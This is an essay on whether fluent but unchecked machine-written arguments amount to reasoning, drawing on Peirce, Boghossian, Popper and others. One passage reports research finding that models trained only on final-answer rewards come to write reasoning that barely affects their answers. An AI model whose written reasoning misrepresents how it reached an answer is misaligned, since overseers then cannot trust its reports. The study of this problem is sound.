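# Whether fluent but unchecked machine-written arguments are reasoning or mere assertion

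## Assertion, argument and inference, and how a language model writes an argument

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that generate text. When someone asks one a question, the reply usually includes an argument that gives reasons for a conclusion. The program writes this argument in seconds, but checking it can take a person much longer, and often nobody does. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program that writes such an argument has reasoned, and about whether the argument gives a reader better grounds for belief than the conclusion would on its own.

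Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease and asks a model what the result means. If the model replies only that the patient probably has the disease, it has made a bare assertion, which is a claim put forward as true without reasons. If it adds that the test detects 90% of cases, so a positive result means a 90% chance of having the disease, it has given an argument. The argument is unchecked if nobody and nothing has tested the figure or the inference drawn from it. In a checked argument, the model might go on to recompute the chance using two more figures (1% of the people who take the test have the disease, and 9% of those without it test positive anyway) and then withdraw its claim that the patient probably has the disease.

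### What an argument adds to an assertion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the act of asserting from the content asserted. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. So a text can contain a sentence that no one is asserting. Philosophers dispute whether a machine's output ever counts as assertion.

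An argument is a structure in which some statements, the premises, offer support to another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives this definition and a second, in which an argument is a complex speech act. The speaker asserts the premises, draws the conclusion, and marks with a "therefore" that it follows from them. An argument in this second sense contains assertions. The longer reply to the patient makes the same claim as the short one, and adds a claim about the test and a claim that the conclusion follows. If nobody has checked any of them, the reader has three untested claims instead of one.

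In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, and a valid argument with true premises is sound. In other arguments, true premises only make the conclusion more likely. The reply about the 90% detection rate fails by either standard even if the figure is right, because the figure describes people who have the disease and the conclusion describes people who test positive. It is still an argument, because the figure is offered as support for the conclusion, even though it doesn't provide that support. Checking an argument therefore requires testing both the premises and the step from them to the conclusion.

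### Inference, and believing for a reason

An argument is what is written on the page, while inference is something a reasoner does. The philosopher Harman (1984) wrote in *Logic and Reasoning* that "reasoning is not argument or proof" but a procedure for revising one's beliefs. His case rests on modus ponens, the rule of logic that *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". The rule has no exceptions, but it is not a rule about what to believe. A person who believes both premises and sees that they lead to something absurd may do better to give up a premise than to accept the conclusion. A person's beliefs also have endless trivial consequences, and filling a finite memory with them would be wasteful. Boghossian (2014) adopts Harman's picture and defines inference as reasoning with beliefs, a process that starts from some beliefs and ends with adding new ones or dropping old ones.

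The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival view, that what people call reasoning is largely the practice of public argument carried out in one's own head. If that is right, skill at arguing is closer to skill at reasoning than Harman's slogan suggests. But even then, a single finished text does not show how its writer arrived at it. The third reply to the patient, for example, reads like a change of mind because it makes a claim and then drops it, but we can't tell from the reply alone whether any change of mind occurred.

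Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, and philosophers use the word in two ways. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, distinguish having justification to believe something from justifiedly believing it. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors who have followed a trial closely and heard evidence that gives them both good reason to think the defendant guilty. One believes he is guilty because of that evidence, while the other believes it because the defendant looks suspicious. Only the first juror believes on the basis of the good reasons they both have, and only the first knows that the defendant is guilty. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it the epistemic basing relation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic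 Basing Relation*).

The same split can occur in someone reading a model's answer. A nurse might have the test's leaflet, which lists the prevalence and the false-positive rate, but reject the 90% figure out of a general dislike of computers. The leaflet contains good reasons to doubt the figure, but the nurse's doubt isn't based on them.

Turri also argues that basing a belief on good reasons is not enough to justify it. Another juror knows that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim and left fingerprints on the weapon, and that several witnesses saw him at the scene. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but her only reason for thinking they point to his guilt is a reading of tea leaves. Her belief is based on good reasons but is still unjustified, because she uses them badly. Similarly, a reader of a machine-written argument may draw its conclusion from true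 premises but trust the step between them only because the paragraph reads well.

### Three questions in one word

When people ask whether a model's output is "reasoning", they may be asking any of the following:

1. Does the text offer support for its conclusion?
2. Did the system that wrote the text infer anything?
3. Is a reader who accepts the conclusion on the strength of the text justified in believing it?

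Whether a text contains a good argument is a separate question from whether the machine that produced it inferred anything. A photocopier that prints a page of Euclid infers nothing, but a reader who follows the proof is justified in believing the theorem. A system might also work out an answer by a sound internal procedure and print only the answer, so that its text contains no argument.

Research on language models often blurs these questions. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) surveys how the field's influential papers use the word "reason" and finds that it has come to describe the format of the output. A model "reasons" in this sense when it prints intermediate steps. Yet definitions in the same literature describe a process, such as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way". Using the word for the output's format can lead readers to mistake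 an observation about the text for a finding about the system.

Whether a language model infers depends partly on what inference requires. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), demanding accounts require a subject who changes her mind in light of reasons she appreciates as reasons, and models cannot reason in this sense if they have no beliefs. Other accounts require only the right kind of internal computation. The model must use a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject matter, as modus ponens does, rather than a learned association such as the one from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat". On these accounts, whether a model infers is an experimental question.

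### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" gets a high probability. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Developers build the model by adjusting the numerical weights of a large network until it predicts the next token well on a corpus that often contains trillions of words. They then train it further on example conversations and on replies that people have ranked, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them.

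A language model learns the form of arguments from its training text. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model picks up that "because" tends to introduce an explanation and that scientific questions call for answers of a certain shape. The mistaken inference "The test detects 90% of cases, so a positive result means a 90% chance" could be a likely continuation simply because enough people have written something like it. The model generates text without a separate step that tests whether a conclusion follows. It produces good and bad arguments in the same way, and the prose gives little sign of which is which. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026) warns in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, "An AI system writes just as fluently when it is wrong".

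Researchers disagree about whether a language model can infer. Højer thinks the way models are trained counts heavily against it, because training matches the statistics of a body of text and nothing in that objective enforces logical consistency. On this view, any logic in the output reflects regularities in the data. Floridi and colleagues hold that models generate candidate explanations but do not validate them. Millière and Buckner reject the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, which they call the redescription fallacy. They argue that the training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what it came to do. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small network of the same type to trace values through chains of variable assignments (if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals 7, what is *a*?). The network relied on shallow shortcuts at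 first but eventually learned a general procedure that worked for any variables and values.

The evidence for large commercial models is less clear. Millière and Buckner also report signs of a general mechanism for syllogisms that other parts of the model can override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Their argument is stronger than Højer's, but it shows only that the training objective cannot settle whether a model infers, and that one has to test the trained model or look inside it.

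### Writing out steps

Reasoning models, which include the most advanced current systems, write a long intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before their final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for everything after it, much as written working does for a person. This lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in a single pass.

The chain of thought is also the earliest point at which a model could check the argument it is writing. It can restate a premise, redo a sum and drop the claim if the results disagree, as in the third reply to the patient. But the same process that writes the argument also writes the check. The words "let me check" may introduce a test that could have changed the answer, or they may just be words that tend to appear at that point, and it takes experiments to tell which.

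### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers teach models to use a chain of thought largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where this works: mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games. In its formula, training maximizes a score equal to the average rate at which the checker accepts the model's answers, minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting version.

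For a mathematics problem, the checking program typically extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this simple but brittle, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. A larger limitation for someone evaluating an argument is that the program does not check the steps, so a model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether its reasoning was good or bad. Developers can also use process rewards, which score the intermediate steps.

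Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how rewarding a model only for its final answer changes its written reasoning. They trained small open models on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning of their main model, which has about three billion parameters, came to affect the answer less as training went on. On 18 tasks it ended up with hardly any influence, which means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures reliably improved where training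 raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A little prior training on good worked examples also helped, so the defect can be fixed. The models were far smaller than the ones most people use.

Even a good score on the first measure would not settle whether the model is making an inference, because something can cause a belief without being a reason for it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives the example of someone who sees Sylvia come in, is so rattled that they drop a cup of tea on their leg, and then believes that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is not evidence for it. Similarly, a chain of thought might change a model's answer even if the model does not base the answer on the argument in the chain.

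Checks during training test a model's answers to other problems. They may make a later argument more likely to be right, and that could be a good reason to trust it, but that argument itself has not yet been checked.

### Generating, testing and revising

People now rarely use a model on its own. The software around it, called a harness, can run a calculation or a literature search when the model's output requests one, then add the result to the text the model continues from. These tools can test a step by means other than next-token prediction. For the patient's question, a few lines of code could do the sum. Floridi and colleagues exempt models augmented by other systems from their verdict, and much current use falls under that exemption.

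Some harnesses put the whole argument through a cycle of review and revision. Liu describes one for research mathematics, called Rethlas. One agent, meaning a model with its own instructions and tools, writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas. A second agent checks the proof and lists its errors and gaps. It starts with a fresh context, so the reasoning that led to the proof cannot sway its verdict. The first agent then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats until the second agent finds no errors or gaps. On a problem about algebraic groups, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof on its own, while Rethlas running GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu's comparison covers only three problems, and Liu works on such systems, but the comparison fits other results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar verify-and-refine procedure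 that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it.

The checker in such a cycle is usually another language model that reads ordinary prose. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that such agents are still prone to subtle logical gaps, especially when they judge their own long proofs.

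A proof checker removes that weakness for arguments that someone can write in a formal language. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a small trusted program tests every step. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Liu, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second. Lean could test the arithmetic in the patient's case just as strictly, but it can't check whether 1% is the right prevalence for the people who come to that clinic.

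## Judging by self-criticism: Peirce's test for reasoning

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) held that people reason only when they compare a conclusion they have drawn with a standard of good inference, and keep or reject it accordingly. He called this self-criticism. Peirce also saw the first machines that could draw conclusions from premises, and he asked whether they reasoned. He gave more than one answer, and his answers apply readily to a model's unchecked argument.

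### From a conclusion to reasoning

In *Ideals of conduct*, from the first of his public Lowell lectures, Peirce (1903) compares reasoning with moral conduct because he regards both as self-controlled conduct. His example is a man who resolves to take a certain tone in a coming conversation, and impresses the resolution on himself so firmly that it guides him even while his mind is on the talk. Afterwards the man compares what he did with his resolution, then with his general intentions, and then with his ideals. Whatever he concludes, he tends to do better next time.

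Reasoning follows a similar course:

1. The reasoner already has norms, or general patterns of good inference, however vague.
2. A conclusion comes to mind, and at that instant the reasoner cannot resist it.
3. The reasoner compares the inference with a norm and asks whether it fits.
4. If it fits, the reasoner approves it and finds it much harder to doubt. If it doesn't, the reasoner drops it.

Control therefore comes after the inference. Peirce says that an idea someone can't help believing but has not checked "is not to be called reasoning". In his notes for the *Adirondack Summer School Lectures* (1905), he writes that reasoning differs from a belief formed by the association of ideas only in being deliberate and controlled. The mistaken reply to the patient could come from association alone, because the words "detects 90% of cases" call up "a 90% chance" in a person as easily as in a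 model.

Peirce gives a standard for each of three kinds of reasoning. Necessary reasoning is sound if the conclusion is true in every conceivable state of the universe in which the premises are true. Probable reasoning may go wrong in a particular case, but it is sound if anyone who keeps following the same procedure must get closer to the truth. Conjecture is defensible if people have some tendency to guess right, because they will then reach the truth eventually, however often they miss.

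The argument that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease fails as necessary reasoning. In a town where nobody has the disease, every positive result would be a false alarm, even though the test would still detect 90% of cases elsewhere. The argument also fails as probable reasoning. With the prevalence of 1% and the false-positive rate of 9% given earlier, about 9 sick people and 89 healthy ones test positive in every 1,000 tested. If a doctor told all of them that they had a 90% chance of being ill, only about 9% would turn out to be ill, and testing more people would not bring that share closer to 90%.

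Peirce adds that a person who draws a rational conclusion thinks that similar reasoning would be right in every analogous case. The town without the disease is an analogous case, and thinking of it is enough to show that the inference fails. Boghossian later proposed a related requirement, the taking condition, that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion.

### Logical machines

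In *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift describes a machine with which the most ignorant person could write books of philosophy, law and mathematics without any talent or study. Peirce recalls the passage in his 1887 article *Logical Machines* and points out that inventors had since built machines that did a little of this work. In *Mechanisms, Deduction, and Semiosis*, Legris and Olezza (2024) remark that a reader today will immediately compare Swift's machine with ChatGPT.

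William Stanley Jevons in Britain and Peirce's former student Allan Marquand in the United States each built a machine that took in premises and displayed what followed from them. In *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript known as MS 831, Peirce remembers watching Marquand's machine work on three premises about a company's board. The board consisted of bondholders and shareholders, no member was both, and all the bondholders were members. Someone turned a crank, and the machine displayed the conclusion that no shareholder was a bondholder.

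In *Logical Machines*, Peirce accepts that machines can reason in one sense. Suppose a builder connects the parts of a machine so that event A always brings about event B, and B always brings about C. A will then bring about C, although the builder made no separate connection between them. The machine has, in effect, reasoned from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C". But in every machine, some relations between the parts lead to others, so Peirce accepts that every machine is a reasoning machine, including a chemist's distilling vessels. This sense of reasoning is too broad to tell us much about a language model.

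He then listed two "inherent impotencies" of machines. The first is a lack of originality and initiative. A machine cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures, and Peirce wondered how anyone could build one that would find its way through a certain geometrical proof of 70 or 80 steps. The second is that a machine has absolute limits, because it can do only what its maker designed it to do, whereas a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper can keep going. Peirce did not consider the lack of initiative a defect because, he wrote, people want a machine to do their business and not its own.

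Legris and Olezza describe another reason Peirce thought mathematics was beyond machines. The proof of an important theorem often introduces an idea that the premises do not contain, such as an extra line in a geometrical figure, and no fixed procedure determines which line to draw.

These doubts have not held up well. Amini (2008), in *Logical Machines*, objects that Charles Babbage had already conceived a general-purpose machine that could carry out any possible procedure, and that the limit on size is only a matter of memory. Computers have since produced proofs far longer than 80 steps. Neither impotence concerns checking, though, since a machine could have initiative and unlimited memory and still never test a conclusion.

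In *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce drops these objections and imagines a much better machine, one that grinds out all the known theorems of arithmetic and advances the subject faster than mathematicians do. He thought building it was only a question of expense. He thinks it would waste a valuable word to refuse to call this a reasoning machine merely because it is not conscious or works by different means from the mind. He treats words like "reasoning" as instruments, whose boundaries people should draw wherever they are most useful.

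Peirce finds the word "reasoning" most useful for separating self-critical thinking from uncritical thinking. Someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without having learned the reason for it may get the right answer. But nothing in the method assures him that the answer is correct, and if the rule does not suit the case, he goes "hopelessly astray". People who reason approve their method deliberately, yet they stay ready to re-examine and improve it, and to criticize their own criticism. He applies the same standard to machines. Unless a machine would correct any defect in itself, it gives no assurance that its conclusions are right, even if it draws every one correctly. That assurance has to come from people's critical examination of the machine.

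So a machine can be accurate without reasoning, and the quality of its arguments is a separate matter. Amini reports Peirce's example of an argument on an ancient tablet, which is as valid now as it was when people could still read the language. Amini also quotes a 1902 text in which Peirce says that a calculating machine's lack of a soul makes its operations no more or less correct. Someone who accepts Peirce's definition of reasoning can therefore still find a model's argument valid, but the reader has to establish this because the way the model wrote the argument doesn't guarantee it.

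Other texts tie reasoning more closely to consciousness. Stjernfelt (2021), in *Conscious Self-Control as Criterion for Reasoning*, quotes Peirce saying that unconscious mental operations cannot be controlled and therefore are not open to criticism. Stjernfelt concludes that, for Peirce, any intelligence capable of self-control would need some type of consciousness. Yet consciousness matters in these passages only because Peirce thought control depended on it. If a machine could review and correct its inferences without being conscious, his argument in *Reasoning and Instinct* gives no reason to deny that it reasons.

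### Reviewing, or being ready to review

In the lecture, an unchecked thought is not reasoning, whereas in the manuscript Peirce stresses that the reasoner is ready to check. He took the second view in a 1905 text that Stjernfelt quotes, where he disagrees with Hume and denies that the check must actually take place. It is enough that the mind could appeal to one, just as a person can act lawfully without going to court, so long as he is confident that a court would uphold what he did.

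The difference matters for snap inferences. Suppose a nurse sees a patient shivering under two blankets and concludes at once that he has a fever. She has not reasoned if reasoning requires an actual review, but she may have if it requires only a readiness to review. In that case, she has reasoned as long as she takes her conclusion to be an instance of a good general pattern and would drop it if the pattern proved faulty.

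Requiring a review would exclude most everyday thinking from reasoning, though Peirce did not regard such thinking as bad. In an 1893 passage that Stjernfelt quotes, Peirce says that people make countless little inferences better unconsciously than they would under "a captious and hypochondriac logic". He wanted deliberate criticism for larger purposes, which would surely include deciding whether to start treatment for a serious disease.

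A model that writes the 90% argument in one pass and stops has not reviewed it, so by the lecture's standard it has not reasoned. It is harder to say whether the model was ready to review the argument, because readiness concerns what would happen in circumstances that have not arisen. To find out, someone would have to give the model a chance to check its argument and see whether it drops the faulty step but keeps the sound ones under the same pressure. A model that reverses itself whenever a user objects would abandon good and bad inferences alike, which is not what Peirce meant by comparing an inference with a norm.

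A model that drafts, tests and revises meets the stricter condition if the test could have led it to reject the draft. Only experiments can show whether it could have.

| | If reasoning requires an actual review | If readiness to review is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A model that answers in one pass | It has not reasoned | It has reasoned only if it would drop faulty steps and keep sound ones when it had the chance to check |
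| A model that revises its draft | It has reasoned if the revision really tested the draft | It has reasoned, and the revision is evidence of its readiness |
| A person's snap inference | The person has not reasoned | The person has reasoned if she would drop the inference on finding it faulty |

Someone who has only the finished text cannot apply the right-hand column, because two systems could print the same argument word for word even if only one of them were disposed to correct it.

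In *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce also sets a more demanding condition, that the machine correct defects in its method. A revising model may correct only its answer. It can fix the patient's figure in one conversation and make the same mistake for somebody else in the next, because its weights do not change between them. Stjernfelt distinguishes narrow self-control, which rejects single bad inferences, from broad self-control, which forms better habits for the future. A revising model can exercise the narrow kind within one answer, but it depends largely on developers to improve its habits by training it on results that a program has checked.

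Peirce finds "an element of self-criticism" even in changes in animal behavior. He reports that bees in a climate of perpetual summer stop storing vast quantities of honey after some generations, though no single bee need have revised its behavior, and that sheep in valleys where poisonous hellebore grows learn not to eat it. By that standard, a model together with the program that trains it shows some self-criticism. But the program usually tests only final answers, so it mainly improves the model's habit of reaching acceptable ones.

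Peirce did not think the boundary was sharp. He expected to find every grade of control in nature, from utter blindness almost to the highest rationality, and he illustrated this with an experiment readers could try at home. The reader covers a sheet of bright red paper with thin muslin, then puts one small square of gray paper under the muslin and an identical one on top, with its own small muslin cover. The square underneath looks green. People who know the trick still see it as green, though less strongly, and the effect fades only with practice. Peirce calls this a fallacy of inference that doesn't readily yield to criticism. The experiment fits poorly with his claim in the lecture that people instantly drop any inference they disapprove of. Similarly, someone can know why the 90% figure is wrong and still be inclined to believe it.

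### The last check

A review of an argument is itself thinking, so it can also go wrong. Someone can review the review, but nobody can keep doing this forever.

Peirce discusses an argument that exploits this point in the manuscript of his first Lowell lecture, *What Makes a Reasoning Sound?* (1903). According to Poggiani (2012), Peirce was rejecting there the views of the logician Christoph Sigwart, who tried to ground logical soundness in subjective feeling. As Peirce presents the argument, people accept a piece of reasoning because it gives them a feeling of logicality. If they criticize it, they do so by more reasoning, which they must either accept because of the same feeling or criticize in turn. They can't go on forever, so they end with reasoning they accept on feeling alone. That feeling must then be as good a sign of soundness as anyone can have. But every piece of reasoning produces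 it in the person doing the reasoning, so no reasoning is better than any other.

Peirce called this argument "a miserable fallacy". In *What Makes a Reasoning Sound?* he replies that it confuses a feeling that accompanies an inference with a judgment that comes after it. In that judgment, the reasoner compares the inference with norms about how thoughts relate to facts. An inference can feel right and still fail the comparison, and it then feels wrong. Peirce adds that a feeling can't cause an act of inference if it doesn't exist before the act, and that nobody reasons that something must be true because it seems true.

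This reply preserves the difference between good and bad reasoning. The town without the disease makes the 90% argument a bad one, however anyone feels about it. But Peirce's check itself needs checking, because people can also misjudge whether an inference fits a norm. He admits in *Reasoning and Instinct* that self-criticism can never be perfectly thorough, because the last act of criticism is always open to criticism itself. People can still have a lasting disposition to criticize and inquire, which assures them that they will eventually get at the truth of a question if anyone ever can.

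The regress also gives a reason to define reasoning by a readiness to question it. If nothing counted as reasoning until further reasoning had reviewed it, each review would need its own review, and nobody would ever have reasoned. A definition that requires actual review has to exempt the last review, but one that requires only readiness needs no exemption, because a person can be ready to question any check without having questioned them all.

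Peirce thought people could add more levels of criticism than machines could. Steam engines had governors to keep them from running too fast. An engineer could add a second governor to control the first, but each addition made the engine more complicated. People could go on controlling their self-control until they ran out of time to act. Stjernfelt considers this a weak argument because it depends on how machines happen to develop. Modern software can have another model check a model's review, and can repeat this as many times as someone is willing to pay for.

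Peirce's assurance applies to inquiry that continues for as long as it needs to, so it offers little comfort to a patient who has to decide about treatment this week. The patient has one argument and perhaps time for one check, and how much that check helps depends on how good it is at finding mistakes.

### Whether a second look is better than the first

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated the value of thinking about one's own beliefs. Part of his case is a version of the regress. If a belief is suspect until the person who holds it has reflected on it, then the results of reflection are suspect too, because the same fallible mind produces them.

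The rest of his case is empirical. As a reliabilist, Kornblith judges a way of forming beliefs by how reliably it produces true ones, and he cites psychological research suggesting that reflection often does badly by this measure. People who examine why they believe something may come up with respectable reasons that had nothing to do with why they believe it, and may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

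The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a classic case of such invented reasons in 1977. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers suggested that position could have mattered, almost all denied it.

If self-criticism is like this, it may only add confidence to an inference. The same worry applies to a model that reviews its own draft, since whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve it.

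Peirce's account allows a good reply, because he does not ask people to report what caused their conclusions. According to Stjernfelt, he was skeptical of introspection all his life. Stjernfelt quotes him comparing the mind to a lawyer who has drawn up a deed. The person who signs it needs to know what it commits him to, not which books the lawyer consulted. Likewise, people can test an inference against a norm without knowing where the inference came from. The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen the stockings, but they could have compared the pairs and found that they were identical.

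Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 times 97 does. In such cases, checking is a different and more reliable process than the one that produced the answer.

Even a reviewer who is no more reliable than the reasoner can help, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a reasoner gets 80 steps out of 100 right, and a reviewer approves 80% of the right steps and 20% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then approves 64 right steps and 4 wrong ones, so about 94% of the approved steps are right. If the reviewer instead shares the reasoner's blind spots and approves 80% of the wrong steps too, it approves 64 right steps and 16 wrong ones, so only 80% of the approved steps are right, the same as before the review.

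Kornblith's objection holds for shared blind spots. So a reader who learns that a model has checked its own argument still needs to know whether such checks catch the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

### What an untested conjecture is good for

The philosopher Karl Popper valued untested ideas for a different reason. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that knowledge grows when people propose bold guesses and then try hard to refute them. In his view, a guess can come from any source, and no source has special authority, but the guess must rule something out so that a test could show it to be false.

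Popper extended this attitude to machine-produced texts. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he imagines a computer that prints a series of books of logarithms. Years may pass before anyone uses the books, and many of the figures may never be read. He argues that the books still contain objective knowledge because someone could read and understand them. On this view, people can use a machine's text without first settling whether the machine reasoned.

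By Popper's standard, an argument has an advantage over a bare assertion. If a model tells the patient only that he probably has the disease, a critic can test only the conclusion. If the model also gives the detection rate and the step from it to the conclusion, the critic can look up the rate and test the step against the example of the town where nobody is ill. The argument is wrong, but critics can see the mistake and correct it.

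Peirce also welcomed conjectures, and thought "reasoning" was an especially fitting name for them. But he justified guessing by people's tendency to guess right, whereas Popper relied on criticism to remove wrong guesses.

Popper's view relies on criticism, so an argument's openness to refutation is not by itself a reason to believe it. He held that no amount of testing proves a theory. He rated theories by the severity of the tests they had survived, and an unchecked argument has survived none. Someone also has to do the criticizing, and a person who receives fifty machine-written arguments in a day can examine only a few. Vague wording makes the work harder. A critic can look up the figure in "The test detects 90% of cases" but will find almost nothing to refute in "The test is generally considered quite reliable."

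## Judging by the step itself: whether premises must be taken to support the conclusion

Peirce looked for reasoning in what people do after they reach a conclusion. Many philosophers who write about inference today look instead at the step that leads to the conclusion. If that step can be an inference before anyone reviews it, a model that writes an argument without reviewing it may still have inferred something. Whether it has depends on what distinguishes drawing a conclusion from arriving at it in some other way.

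### The taking condition

In Boghossian's standard example of an inference, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. His thoughts about the rain cause his belief about the streets, but one thought can also cause another without any inference. Boghossian's example of this is a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world, without inferring the second thought from the first.

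Boghossian proposed in 2014 that a person who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason, a requirement known as the taking condition. The first man takes the rain to show that the streets are wet, while the depressed man doesn't take the fun he is having to show anything about the world. The second part of the condition is needed because the first man could see that the rain supported the conclusion but believe it only because a neighbor had told him the streets were wet, in which case he would not have inferred it from the rain.

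Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, finds the idea that premises must be taken to support the conclusion in Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because one knows other truths that justify it. Unlike Boghossian's wording, Frege's excludes everyone who reasons badly or from false premises. For example, a patient who concludes from a test's 90% detection rate that he has a 90% chance of being ill may mistakenly take the rate to support that conclusion, but he has still made an inference.

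Boghossian thinks the condition explains other facts about inference too. Nobody can infer Fermat's last theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, and he suggests this is because nobody can see directly that the axioms support it. It is also very odd to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes tell you nothing about tests." If inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion, the speaker is contradicting himself.

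Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, adds an argument from responsibility. He is interested in inference as the process by which people base some of their beliefs on others. That basis can be good or bad, and others can hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly. He rules out "machine inferences" in one sentence, because people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though they might at best hold the designers, builders or users responsible.

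This settles the matter quickly, and it depends on his choice of subject. Smithies points out in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that people don't hold toddlers or animals responsible for what they do either, yet they act for reasons, both good and bad. So if nobody blames a creature for its reasoning, that doesn't show that it makes no inferences. Someone who thinks that models infer can give the same reply.

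### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) causes trouble for the taking condition. Achilles wants a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a short geometrical argument:

- A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

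The tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant C, and he does. But the tortoise can then ask why he should accept Z on the basis of these three premises. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants D too, and he can go on like this forever without accepting Z.

Suppose that taking is a belief. The patient believes that the test detects 90% of cases, and also believes that this supports a 90% chance of illness. If the second belief works as an extra premise, the taking condition applies again, and he must also believe that the two beliefs together support the conclusion. This third belief needs a fourth, and so on. Nobody can hold infinitely many premises, so on this reading nobody would infer anything.

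Boghossian distinguishes two problems. The ingress regress concerns how a person comes to take the premises to support the conclusion, and the egress regress concerns how that taking leads to the conclusion. The ingress regress arises if people arrive at each taking by inference, because every inference then needs an earlier one. He answers that the basic takings are intuitions, which need no justification from something else. It simply strikes a person that whenever *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are true, *q* must be true as well.

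In response to the egress regress, Boghossian gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides his strokes without him having to infer anything during the rally. Taking premises to support a conclusion could guide a person to that conclusion in the same way. Smithies doubts that the example helps, because the player hits a backhand only by combining his general intention with the belief that the ball is now coming to his left. Going from "if the ball comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand" and "it's coming to my left" to "I'll hit a backhand now" looks like an inference made too fast for conscious thought. Smithies doesn't claim to have shown that Boghossian's kind of guidance is impossible, but he knows of no clear case of it.

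Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress arises whether what a person takes to be the case is general or particular. If it is general, such as "any conclusion of this form follows from premises of that form", the person must recognize the present case as an instance, which is another inference. If it concerns only the present case, the person must still derive it from something general, because people can make endlessly many inferences of a given kind, and that derivation is also an inference. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because an unconscious system can't complete an infinite series of steps either.

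Wright concludes that at some point a mind must move appropriately from one state to another without any further state that licenses the move. Once philosophers admit such moves, they have no good reason to deny that some inferences are among them.

The regress also means that no number of added sentences would show that a model took its premises to support anything. A model can follow the 90% claim with "This follows because the test is accurate", and then defend that sentence with another. Each addition is another line in Achilles's notebook, and a reader can accept every line and still ask whether the conclusion follows.

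### Inferring without taking

Even without the regress, the taking condition seems too demanding. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Smithies thinks she has learned by inference that her father is home, though she presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian replies that takings can be tacit. People who have learned to operate a phone stop thinking about the rules, but the rules still guide them. He also conjectures that children grasp a general notion of "follows from" at around three or four. Smithies answers that this is too late for the toddler. He also thinks tacit takings conflict with Boghossian's answer to the ingress regress. In that answer, an intuition could justify an inference because it was a conscious experience, which a tacit taking is not.

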